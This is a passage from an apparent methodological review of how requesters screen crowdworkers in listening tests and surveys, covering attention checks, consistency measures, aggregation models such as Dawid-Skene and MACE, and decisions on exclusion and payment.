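If 10 of 100 workers are guessing, requiring correct answers to all five two-way gold questions will remove nearly all the guessers and about 20 of the 90 honest workers. Allowing one mistake removes eight guessers and two honest workers. Unless cheating is very common, allowing one mistake is better.

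Checks with more options are more efficient, as the last row shows, but the requester has to pay for every check. Five checks among 50 clips add 10% to the work. Naderi and colleagues used one trap for every five clips, which adds 20%.

*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) used checks that allow for some mistakes. Workers compared pairs of tasks and said which would take longer. They first had to get at least seven of eight obvious practice pairs right. A worker who guesses does this 3.5% of the time, while an honest worker with 95% accuracy does it 94% of the time. Later, five pairs appeared twice with the order reversed, and the researchers removed anyone who contradicted themselves on more than two. This catches workers who always click the first option, because they contradict themselves on all five pairs. A worker who guesses has a 50% chance of passing, so the repeats add little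 protection against random clicking.

These figures assume that each worker either guesses throughout or pays attention throughout. A worker who listens to half the clips and guesses on the rest would get a five-option trap right 57.5% of the time and pass the rule in the last row about 30% of the time, so a few checks can't reliably catch this worker.

It therefore helps to add up the results from all of a worker's tasks. According to Deutsche Telekom, the researchers in the trapping experiment threw out a set of five ratings if the worker failed its trap, but kept the same worker's other sets. Someone clicking at random through all 40 sets with the spoken message would pass about eight traps by luck, and the 40 ratings in those eight sets would stay in the data. Counting the 32 failures together would leave no doubt about that worker.

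### Asking people to write something

Attention checks caught very little in a comparison of platforms for voice research. In *Utilizing Online, Crowdsourced Platforms for Large-N Data Collection in Voice Science*, Apfelbach, Cantor-Cutiva and Hunter (2025) collected 641 responses to surveys about vocal fatigue, personality and communication, and found grounds to exclude 81 (12.6%).

| Check | Responses it identified |
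|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 38 |
| Contradictory answers about personality | 25 |
| Language and cultural screening | 19 |
| Suspicious internet address | 10 |
| Duplicate ID | 8 |
| Attention checks | 4 |

The numbers add up to more than 81 because some responses failed several checks. Exclusion rates were 14.9% on Mechanical Turk, 4.0% on Connect and 6.4% among students. The Connect and student rates represent only four and three people, too few for a meaningful comparison between the two groups.

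Kay also found that removing Mechanical Turk workers who failed common attention checks did not fix the contradictory answers. Huang and colleagues dropped 59 of the 207 responses to their survey for spam or missing answers, and found that required written answers made spam easiest to spot.

These results don't prove that open-ended questions are nearly ten times as accurate as attention checks, because a researcher has to judge the written answers and may mistake a tired or less fluent person for a careless one. Chatbots can also write good answers, so the method has probably become less useful. But a question such as "What was wrong with the worst clip you heard?" takes only half a minute to answer, and a reply of "very good survey" is much better evidence of carelessness than a single odd rating.

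### Tasks that attract fewer cheaters

Eickhoff and de Vries tried to make cheating unattractive. They compared two tasks in which workers judged web pages. In one, which paid 2 cents, workers judged whether a page was relevant to a search. In the other, which paid 5 cents, they judged how suitable a page was for children of different ages and answered questions about their own experience of guiding children online. The researchers counted as a cheater, for a given set of ten judgements, any worker who missed an easy question, such as whether a page was in English, or disagreed with the majority at least half the time.

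By this definition, 37.3% were cheating on the relevance task and 2.2% on the task about children. With gold questions, the rates fell to 28.4% and 1.6%. The choice of task therefore made a much bigger difference than the gold questions. Eickhoff and de Vries suggest that people who only want quick money avoid unfamiliar tasks that require thought. The tasks also differed in pay and difficulty, so it is unclear which feature deterred cheats.

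Their next experiment was better controlled because it changed only how they grouped the relevance judgements. When workers judged one page against ten different searches, 28.4% cheated. With ten pages for one search, the figure was 21.9%, and with a new page and a new search each time it was 18.5%. Variety makes it harder for workers to click through by habit or automate the work. It also slows honest workers, so requesters should account for the extra time when setting pay.

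In a listening test, the requester could get the same variety by mixing sentences and voices instead of playing one sentence from ten systems in a row. This suits MOS tests better than MUSHRA tests, where listeners need to compare versions of the same sentence.

Large batches also attracted more cheats, presumably because a cheat can reuse the same trick many times. The rate rose significantly once a batch contained at least ten tasks. Eickhoff and de Vries suggest posting several small batches, one after another. In their large batches, new cheats became rarer as the tasks ran out. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, found the opposite pattern on Prolific, where people who joined later took longer and passed fewer checks. The first few dozen workers may therefore be better or worse than those who follow, so a requester should keep checking throughout.

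### Clearer instructions

Some apparent cheating is the requester's fault. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of 56 language tasks on Mechanical Turk in August 2021. A quarter of the tasks had technical problems, and 28% had instructions that were incomplete, ambiguous or off topic.

Huynh and colleagues' toolkit for dialogue evaluations prompts the requester to explain what the data is for and to give examples and counterexamples, with a reason for each. It can also insert gold questions and repeated items, and it gives workers a box for reporting problems. Huynh and colleagues recommend posting a small part of the job first, so that a confusing question spoils 20 answers instead of 2,000. They didn't test whether tasks built this way produce better data, and their advice rests mainly on earlier research.

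In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 31.6% of workers said that their effort is affected when a task is hard to understand, and 69.1% said that they would like to know the purpose of a subjective question when it is unclear. For a voice test, it might be enough to say that the voice will read news to drivers, and that a flat delivery counts as a fault but an unfamiliar accent doesn't.

Such guidance also changes what the test measures. Chiang and colleagues got different rankings of the same three voices when they told listeners to consider different things. The requester should decide what workers should consider before writing the examples, and give every worker the same examples.

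### Whether higher pay buys better work

Studies have found different effects of pay on the quality of crowdsourced work. Huynh and colleagues cite some in which higher pay improved the data, one in which quality rose and then fell, and others in which pay affected only how quickly the work was done. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) offers a good explanation for part of this variation.

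In one experiment, researchers paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers learned, after accepting the task, that they would get another $1 whatever they did. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered nothing extra. Workers who had to find 75% of the mistakes that others had found to get the dollar also averaged 1.3 more. The conditional bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it.

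Other workers got no bonus but were promised payment if they found at least one mistake. They found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the promise. Fear of rejection therefore raised the number of mistakes found by about as much as a dollar bonus did, on a task that paid fifty cents. This fits the payoff condition, in which higher pay deters cheating only if the worker could lose it.

Ho and colleagues conclude that money helps when extra effort can improve the work. In some earlier experiments the task was so easy that people did it well for very little pay, and in another the bonus was only 3 cents. Extra effort clearly helps workers find errors in a long summary. It helps much less when they rate a five-second clip, because after listening properly once there is little more to do. Robertson and Yoon also found in *You Get What You Pay For* that the amount and structure of pay substantially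 affected Mechanical Turk workers' effort and attention.

A bonus is harder to design for opinions than for spelling. If it depends on agreement with other workers, people will try to guess the popular answer instead of giving their own. The requester can avoid this by tying the bonus to gold questions, but in a study by Schmidtová and colleagues, most workers failed at least one check despite such a bonus.

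Very high pay may do harm. One worker told Huang and colleagues that people rush through such tasks to finish as many as possible before others take them all. This is only one worker's opinion, and limiting the number of tasks per worker would reduce any such rushing. Workers in the survey wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average, and both Huang and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues recommend about $15.

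Huynh and colleagues set the rate from the average time several people take to do the task. Fair pay is useful even where it doesn't make anyone listen more closely. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik report in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* that earlier studies found higher pay and fuller instructions each reduced dropout. Dropout can bias a test if, for example, the listeners who give up are the ones who find the synthetic voice most tiring.

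## Finding bad responses in the collected data

Some careless answers will get past the screening and the checks built into the task. A requester can look for them in the finished data by examining how long each worker took, whether the worker's answers are consistent with each other, and how well they agree with other workers' answers. Each of these methods misses some cheats and flags some honest workers.

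### Completion time and identical answers

A time rule flags anyone who finished faster than the task could be done. In a listening test, the total length of the clips sets a firm minimum, but in a text task the requester has to assume a reading speed. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense reasoning about how long things last, required at least five seconds per task, a limit that stops only people who barely look at the page.

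Response times near the end of a session can be more revealing than the average. In *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues had people compare six versions of the same recording in all 15 possible pairs. They marked a run of 15 as suspicious if it contradicted the consensus on any of the five clearest pairs. Suspicious and ordinary runs took about equally long over the first two comparisons. By the last few, people typically spent 2 to 3 seconds on each decision in suspicious runs and 5 to 10 seconds in the others. The researchers still did not exclude anyone directly for their timing, because a cheat who knows the rule can wait before answering. In the study by Ji and colleagues, workers who failed the degraded-chatbot check had even taken slightly longer than those who passed.

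An unnaturally steady pace can be a sign of automated responses. Su Lab (2015) paid workers on the CrowdFlower platform to judge whether passages said that a chemical caused a disease. One careful worker spent about 250 seconds on the first page of six passages, then gradually but unevenly sped up. Another waited about two hours after the first page, then submitted a page roughly every 45 seconds. That worker also gave the same answer to all 121 passages, and the lab concluded that the worker was probably a computer program.

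Looking for identical answers exposed cheats who had passed the test questions. Five workers gave the same answer for all 230 of their passages, yet got between 87% and 98% of the 52 test questions right, well above the 70% pass mark. Since they varied their answers on the test questions, they must have had some way of recognising those questions.

The rule needs plenty of answers from each worker, though. It also flagged someone who had judged only five passages, spent about 100 seconds on each, and answered "no relation" every time. If that is the right answer for 65% of passages, an honest worker will give it five times in a row 12% of the time. In a MOS test of similar voices, an attentive listener may also give a long run of 4s, so the requester should include a clearly bad clip before treating a run as suspicious. A cheat can avoid being flagged by alternating between 3 and 4.

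Bogus respondents make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to finish and collect the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center report, Mercer (2026) notes that studies by Pew and others found that checks for speed and identical answers miss most of these respondents.

### Position and repeated items

Buchholz and Latorre counted how often each worker preferred the second sample. This check works only when each worker gives many answers. If each system's sample comes first in half the pairs, a requester can also estimate the share of automatic clicks across the whole test. Suppose attentive workers prefer system A by 60% to 40%, but one answer in ten is an automatic click on the first sample. A then gets 64% of the answers when it comes first and 54% when it comes second. The 10-point gap equals the share of automatic clicks.

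The estimate needs a lot of data, since its margin of error is about 9 points with 500 answers. It doesn't identify who clicked automatically, and it misses random clickers. Attentive listeners can also show an order effect, perhaps because they remember the last sample they heard more clearly.

Repeating some items tests whether a worker's answers are consistent. On a five-point scale, two random ratings of the same clip are within one point 52% of the time. If a careful listener's ratings are that close 95% of the time, a rule requiring at least eight close matches out of ten repeats lets through 7% of random clickers and fails about 1% of careful listeners. But ten repeats are a lot to add to a short test, and a worker who gives everything a 4 always passes. Careful people may also change their minds as they get used to the scale, as the teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues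 sometimes did.

### Circular preferences

Comparisons can be checked for consistency without repeating any of them. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2009) used this principle to verify crowdsourced judgements of sound and video. Their measure, the transitivity satisfaction rate, is the number of times the principle holds divided by the number of times it could apply.

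For each group of three samples, a consistent worker's answers form one chain, such as A over B over C, which passes. If the answers go in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, there are three chains to test and all of them fail. With *T* consistent groups and *C* circles, the rate is therefore

T / (T + 3C)

Six samples make 20 groups of three. The last column below gives the probability that someone who clicks at random in all 15 comparisons will do at least this well.

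| Circles | Transitivity satisfaction rate | Chance for a random clicker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 51% |

*Quadrant of Euphoria*, by Chen, Chang and colleagues, sets the pass mark at 0.8, which allows one circle among six samples. Wu and colleagues searched for the mark that best separated trustworthy from untrustworthy runs and chose 0.75, with a true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 14%. They had no confirmed cheats to test it on, so they labelled a run untrustworthy if the person disagreed with the consensus on the clearest pairs or rushed the last two decisions. The two rates therefore measure agreement with these rules, which themselves misclassify some runs.

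In the test of compressed music, the 0.75 rule discarded 128 of 262 runs, some of which may have come from people who were listening honestly. A listener who can't tell two neighbouring versions apart won't create a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A), whichever one they choose, but someone who has to guess among three will create one a quarter of the time. If all six sound the same, an honest listener does no better than someone clicking at random. In a video test where the differences were subtle, 69% of laboratory runs reached 0.8, nearly twice the share among online participants. Chen, Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, since the laboratory participants had made an average of 115 comparisons each and the online participants 18.

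A transitivity check needs a more lenient pass mark when workers can answer "no preference". *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that preferences were transitive in over 90% of groups of three when workers had to choose a winner, but in only about 75% when they could call a tie.

A worker who always picks the worse sample will get a perfect score on this measure, although their answers on the clearest pairs will reveal the problem. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (2014) points out that the measure also requires each worker to judge every pair. That is reasonable for six systems, but ten would require 45 comparisons from each worker.

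### CrowdMOS and agreement with other workers

MOS ratings cannot contain circular preferences, so the usual approach is to compare each worker with the rest of the crowd. *CROWDMOS* (Ribeiro, Florencio and colleagues, 2011) presented a method and free software for running MOS tests on Mechanical Turk, with workers listening at home on their own equipment. The requester calculates each item's average score from everyone's ratings and its average score from one worker's ratings, then measures the correlation between the two sets of averages. If the correlation is below 0.25, the requester removes that worker's ratings.

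Using correlation protects workers who are merely harsh or generous. If the crowd gives five voices 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and a worker gives them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 0.97, even though the worker's scores are more than a point lower on average. For the same reason, the rule doesn't detect someone who listens but inflates every score. The correlation is undefined for a worker who gives identical ratings throughout, so the requester needs a separate rule for that case.

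How well the 0.25 threshold works depends on the number of items and how much they differ. The table uses assumed underlying correlations between a careful listener's ratings and the crowd's of 0.5 when the items clearly differ and 0.3 when they are similar.

| Items rated | Random clickers kept | Careful listeners removed, clear differences | Careful listeners removed, similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
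| 10 | 24% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 14% | 11% | 41% |
| 50 | 4% | 2% | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | less than 1% | 30% |

When the systems are similar in quality, the rule removes many careful people even after 100 ratings. The requester can reduce this problem by including a few items of obviously different quality.

The requester should also exclude a worker's own ratings from the average they are compared with. Suppose five people rate each clip and one of them clicks at random. If the clips' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and honest ratings vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.9, the random clicker's ratings will have a correlation of about 0.47 with the full average, only because they make up a fifth of it. With 20 raters per clip, the correlation falls to about 0.14.

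Ribeiro and colleagues checked the method against laboratory scores from the Blizzard Challenge, a competition between text-to-speech systems, and found the crowd's results accurate and repeatable. This supports the method as a whole, of which the 0.25 rule is only one part. Wu and colleagues object that the rule works only if the requester has already collected many ratings and cheats are a small minority. If most people click carelessly, the few who listen will be the ones whose ratings differ from the crowd's.

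### Estimating reliability and the right answers together

A simple average or majority vote gives every remaining worker the same weight. Giving reliable workers more weight would be better, but identifying them requires the right answers, which are hard to find without knowing who is reliable. In the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the right answers and each worker's reliability together.

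*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the Dawid-Skene model one of the most influential in crowdsourcing. The model assumes that each item has an unobserved true answer. It also assumes that each worker has a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the worker is to give each answer for each possible true answer. The software first guesses the true answers, for example by majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate every worker's table. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

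Suppose a worker labels 95% of fluent sentences and 40% of non-fluent sentences as "fluent". A "fluent" label from this worker raises the odds that the sentence is fluent by a factor of 2.4, while a "not fluent" label raises the odds that it isn't by a factor of 12. A majority vote gives both answers the same weight.

This much detail requires a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each worker's table has 20 separate numbers to estimate, and some workers give only about 20 ratings. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the data as if they were real. The simplest version of the model has only one number to estimate per worker.

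*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes MACE (multi-annotator competence estimation), a simpler model designed to account for cheats. The model assumes that, on each item, a worker either gives the true answer or is "spamming", which means answering without regard to the item. Each worker has a reliability (the probability of not spamming on an item) and a set of habits when spamming, such as always clicking the first option.

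For example, suppose three workers choose between A and B. Their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and when spamming they are equally likely to choose either answer. The most reliable worker chooses A and the other two choose B.

- If A is true, the first worker says A with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and each of the others says B with probability 0.4. Together, these answers have a probability of 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152.
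- If B is true, the first worker says A with probability 0.05, and each of the others says B with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Together, these answers have a probability of 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018.

If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 0.89, although a majority vote would choose B. The result depends heavily on the reliabilities, which the model also has to estimate. If the first worker's reliability were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the probability of A would be 0.57.

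Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of Mechanical Turk data for which experts had supplied the correct answers. The table shows how closely different measures of a worker's reliability correlated with the share of items the worker got right.

| Measure | Whether one sentence follows from another | Order of events | Meaning of a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement with others | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
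| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, best version | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

MACE was clearly better at identifying reliable workers, but it improved the final answers much less. Its accuracy was 93%, 94% and 99% on the three tasks, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority voting. Most of these workers were good enough that their errors usually cancelled out.

### When people disagree or cheats agree

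These models assume that every item has one true answer. That is reasonable for the meaning of a word, but not for which of two voices is more pleasant. Suppose 60 listeners like fast speech and 40 like slow speech, and all of them answer honestly. MACE would probably treat the faster voice as the right answer in every pair and the 40 as spammers. The full Dawid–Skene model could learn that these 40 always choose the wrong voice, so that their votes for a slow voice count as evidence for the fast one. Either way, the model would give the faster voice a probability near 1 of being the right answer, though only 60% of listeners prefer it.

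Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this risk on two opinion datasets in which researchers had already labelled some people as spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether 350 items contained harmful language, and 19 of those people were labelled as spammers. The other was Huang and colleagues' survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 40 were labelled as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone using MACE, chance-corrected agreement, and CrowdTruth, which allows for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked people and compared these removals with the spammer labels.

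In the workers' survey, no method classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in, so at least half of the people each method removed were not labelled as spammers, however few it removed. With the harmful-language ratings, MACE and chance-corrected agreement helped only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they were most accurate at 2% to 4%. Removing more people moved the average answers away from those of the genuine participants. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% by these methods, even though 15% and 19% of the people in their two datasets were labelled as spammers.

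Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer throughout, so their answers were less random than those of honest people. On a subjective task, someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with others more than a thoughtful person with unusual views does. The spammer labels came from a mixture of attention checks, timing and manual review, so some may be wrong, and two datasets are too few to establish how common each type of spammer is.

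Requesters can also fool themselves by removing workers until the rest agree. Hovy and colleagues point out that dropping the worst outlier always improves agreement, even if that person's work was good, until only one worker is left. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* used MACE to score workers and repeated its filtering on each batch until agreement reached 0.6, a level the paper treats as substantial. The final agreement is poor evidence of quality, because the researchers would have kept filtering until they got it.

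The models also assume that workers make their errors independently. Suppose three of five workers copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right on 60% of two-way questions, while the other two are careful and right on 80%. The three who copy always agree, so a model will probably rate them as almost perfect. The careful workers match the chatbot only 56% of the time, so the model will probably rate them as little better than guessers. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) found that adding simulated workers who all gave the same random answer to each item made both majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model less accurate, and that accuracy fell further as more of these workers were added.

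### Scoring workers when some answers come from AI

A newer method looks for agreement between workers that a chatbot's answers can't explain. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the requester also ask a language model some or all of the questions, then group those questions by the model's answer. Within each group, a worker gains points when their answer matches another worker's answer to the same question and loses points when it matches another worker's answer to a different question.

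For example, suppose the model prefers summary A in 100 pairs, and two careful workers each prefer B in 30 of them. If each worker chose those 30 at random, they would both pick B in about 9 pairs. If they both pick B in 20, they have probably noticed something that the model missed. A worker who copies the model always picks A. That worker, like one who clicks at random, agrees with other people equally often on the same question and on different ones, and so scores about zero.

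The researchers tested the method by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats who copied a model's answers, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured the probability that an honest worker would score higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On preferences between chatbots' answers, their method averaged 0.85 when the cheats copied GPT-4, compared with 0.68 for the Dawid–Skene model and 0.65 for simple agreement. In three tests on offensive language, it scored 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the Dawid–Skene model. The older methods often did better when no cheats copied a model.

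Even 0.85 would be too low to justify excluding people automatically, since some honest workers scored below the average cheat. The researchers also had to treat all the original workers as honest, although some probably weren't. The method works best when the requester's model resembles the one the cheats use. If newer models predict people's preferences better than GPT-4 did, there will be less agreement among careful workers that the model doesn't already predict.

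Other researchers have tried to build such scores into workers' pay. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes a way to pay for comparisons without knowing the right answers. In a test on people's rankings of sushi, the method would generally have paid them more for their real answers than for uninformed ones. The payments were calculated afterwards, so the test couldn't show whether they would make anyone more careful. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method to score AI models instead of workers.

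Comparing workers directly with a model is simpler but riskier. *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of features mentioned in car adverts, had a language model redo all 5,440 of its annotators' records. The researchers had decided in advance to flag only annotators who agreed poorly with both the model and other people. Too few records had more than one annotator, so this rule flagged none of the 44 annotators. The researchers then removed two who agreed poorly with the model, one on the basis of six records. A manual review confirmed that both had misread the task. Without such a review, this kind of screening would penalise people for disagreeing with the model and reward anyone who copied answers from a similar model.

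### A complete procedure for MUSHRA tests

Lechler and colleagues combined screening before, during and after a MUSHRA test of speech codecs, which compress speech for transmission. Workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific needed a success rate above 97% and at least 100 completed tasks. They took a hearing test and had three attempts at a training question, in which they had to rate the hidden reference highest and the anchor lowest. The main task used 40 recordings averaging 6.4 seconds, four codecs, and a heavily compressed anchor.

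The researchers disqualified listeners who failed more than 20% of the questions in a block. A listener failed a question by rating the anchor above the hidden reference or by giving everything except the anchor the same score. The researchers also removed individual scores that were far from the rest.

The disqualification rule is fairly lenient in short blocks. A block had up to 26 samples, enough for four questions with six samples each. Since 20% of four is less than one, the researchers set the threshold at one failure, which seems to mean that a second failure disqualified the listener. Someone who moved the sliders at random would put the anchor above the reference half the time and would avoid disqualification in a four-question block 31% of the time. The training question was harder to pass by chance. If it also had six samples, the same listener would have about a 10% chance of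 passing in three attempts.

None of these rules checks the scores between the reference and the anchor, so a worker who found those two and then scored the four codecs carelessly would pass. An honest listener who couldn't hear any difference between the codecs and the reference could fail by giving them all 100.

Both platforms ranked the codecs in the same order as the company's expert listeners. The researchers ran the test twice on each platform, several months apart.

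| | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per item needed for stable results | about 15 | about 25 |
| Correlation with experts | 0.95 in both runs | 0.89 and 0.90 |
| Correlation between the two runs | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Scores from the two Mechanical Turk runs agreed almost perfectly with each other but less well with the experts' scores, so random error alone can't explain the difference. Mechanical Turk workers' scores were also further from the experts' than Prolific workers' scores were, particularly for medium-quality codecs.

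The study has no unscreened group for comparison, so it shows that the whole procedure can reproduce experts' rankings, but not how much the exclusions contributed. The platforms also had different entry filters. Prolific's workers reported English as their first language and no hearing difficulties, so comparing them with the other workers doesn't isolate the effect of the platform.

### Three methods compared on the same people

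The Pew study kept everyone, so Mercer could compare the data before and after each method of screening. Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults in November 2024, recruited through an online marketplace where anyone can sign up. The first method asked four trap questions about things that almost certainly weren't true, such as having visited the International Space Station or using a made-up social network called Fizzypress, and flagged anyone who answered "yes" to at least one. The second was Sentry, an automated system from CloudResearch that asks a few questions and examines the person's device and connection. The third kept only people who gave a name and address that matched a commercial file of American voters.

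| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Trap questions and Sentry improved the data by similar amounts without eliminating the problem, but Sentry removed more than twice as many people. The measure of yes-saying favours the trap questions, since removing people who say yes to absurd questions is bound to remove many who say yes to everything. The trap questions also did slightly better at reducing the advantage of being listed first, which is a more independent test.

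Keeping only people who matched the voter file made the data worse because it removed many careful people who valued their privacy. Among those who declined to give their details, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also matched the file, possibly by giving someone else's details.

The bogus answers also favoured one candidate. Among people whose written answers were problematic, Donald Trump led Kamala Harris by 29 points, although Pew had randomised the order of the candidates. In an earlier Pew study, people who said yes to almost everything had claimed to support Joe Biden in 2020 by similarly large margins. Mercer suggests that many of these respondents name whoever won. Randomising the order does not protect against people who choose the more familiar name.

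## Deciding whom to exclude, whom to pay and what to report

A requester who finds suspicious responses must decide whether to drop a particular answer, whether to drop everything from that worker, and whether to refuse payment. Refusing payment requires much stronger evidence than dropping an answer, because a mistaken refusal costs the worker money and damages their record, whereas the requester loses only one rating by dropping a good answer. A single rule, such as rejecting anyone who fails a check, is therefore unsuitable for all three decisions.

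| What happened | The affected answers | The worker's other answers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip failed to load | Drop | Keep | Pay |
| The requester sent the wrong clips | Drop | Keep any that are valid | Pay |
| The worker's ratings look random | Drop | Drop, under a rule set in advance | Pay |
| The worker entered a payment code without opening the test | None | None | Refuse |

The researchers behind *SpeechSplice* paid in full the ten workers to whom they had sent the wrong clips.

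### How strict to be

Suppose 100 workers compare two systems, 15 of whom cheat. The 85 honest workers prefer system A by 60% to 40%. Every worker gets four attention checks. An honest worker passes each check 95% of the time, and a cheat passes each one half the time. A lenient exclusion rule allows one failed check, and a strict rule allows none.

| | No exclusion | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
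|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats kept, out of 15 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Honest workers removed, out of 85 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| A's share if cheats answer at random | 58.5% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Number of honest workers who would give an equally precise result | 72 | 79 | 68 |
| A's share if every cheat chooses B | 51% | 57% | 59% |

If the cheats answer at random, the strict rule is worse than excluding no one. It removes nearly all the cheats, but it also discards so many good answers that the test becomes less likely to detect A's lead. If the cheats all favour B, the strict rule gives the most accurate result. The lenient rule helps in both cases, so it is a sensible default when the requester doesn't know whether the cheats answer at random or favour one system.

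The strict rule can also introduce a bias of its own if the 16 honest workers it removes have different preferences from the rest.

The number of workers excluded can depend heavily on the rule. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) used three kinds of check on 564 workers. Of these, 126 (22%) failed at least one kind, but only 6 (1%) failed all three. The rule made little difference in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), which allowed participants to fail one of four checks, because only one of the participants it kept had failed any.

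Some checks are too unreliable to justify excluding anyone. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) compared online and laboratory participants in a test of animated characters. Of the 72 participants, 32 failed at least one check that used two identical videos, with no significant difference between the groups. Failing such a check is weak evidence of cheating, because supervised participants in the laboratory failed about as often as unsupervised ones online.

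In practice, the checks may also catch fewer cheats than in the example. In a study by the Pew Research Center, 76% of bogus survey respondents passed both an attention check and a speed check.

### When the minority is honest

Rules that exclude workers for disagreeing with the average can remove people because of where they come from. In the experiments by Chiang and colleagues, American workers on Mechanical Turk gave the synthetic voice FastSpeech2 an average of 3.73, while British workers gave it 2.64. Suppose 90 such Americans and 10 such Britons rate this voice, and individual workers' averages vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.4. The overall average is 3.62, and a rule that drops everyone more than 0.8 points away from it will remove about seven of the ten Britons but only about five of the 90 Americans. It might even remove the more careful listeners,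 since Americans on Prolific were almost as critical of this voice as the British.

The correlation rule in CrowdMOS would be fairer to the Britons, who put the clips in nearly the same order as the Americans. But it would still remove listeners who honestly preferred a different order, such as Scots who liked a Scottish voice best in a mostly American crowd. Before excluding anyone for disagreement, a requester should check whether the flagged listeners share an accent, country or age group. If they do, reporting their scores separately is better than excluding them.

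### Whether attention checks remove some groups more than others

Several large surveys suggest that inattentive respondents differ from attentive ones. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* found that inattention was more common among young and less educated people. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention also varied with gender, survey experience and device, and warned that removing inattentive people would probably bias the remaining sample.

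Some of these differences may come from the checks themselves. When YouGov removed a line break from an attention check, significantly more people with small screens passed. Phone users tend to be younger, poorer and less educated, so a layout that works badly on a phone can make these groups look careless.

Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, compared 33 people who had repeatedly failed attention checks with 919 who had met all of a study's requirements. The groups differed significantly on eight of ten questionnaires. Those who failed reported more symptoms of ADHD, autism and anxiety, and less self-control. But people who answer without reading tend to score near the middle of a scale, which can look like more symptoms than usual, so carelessness alone could explain some of the differences.

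There is also evidence against a general demographic bias. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, Braitman, Strowger and colleagues (2022) report two studies, with 407 and 528 students, in which failing a check was unrelated to most demographic characteristics, although it was more common among Black students. Recruitment may explain part of that difference. Students who took part for course credit failed more often than those recruited by email, and in the smaller study 39% of the course-credit group were Black, compared with 21% of the others.

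Even a clear difference in failure rates between groups may barely change an overall score. Suppose a sample has 100 younger and 100 older listeners, and the checks remove 20 of the younger group and 10 of the older. The younger group's share falls from 50% to 47%. If the two groups' average ratings differ by half a point, the overall average moves by less than 0.02. The requester can correct this by weighting the remaining younger listeners slightly more, but that won't help if the younger people who failed would have rated the voice differently from those who passed.

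Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out attention checks. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) collected 29,259 true-or-false answers from people in Britain to compare with those of language models. It used no checks, partly because they can leave young and less educated people under-represented. But careless answers make people look less capable than they are. If careful people are right 90% of the time and a tenth of the sample guesses at random, the human average is 86%, and a model that scores 88% will wrongly seem to beat careful people. For a comparison like this, it would be better to include a few easy checks and report the human score with and without the people who failed them.

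### Refusing payment

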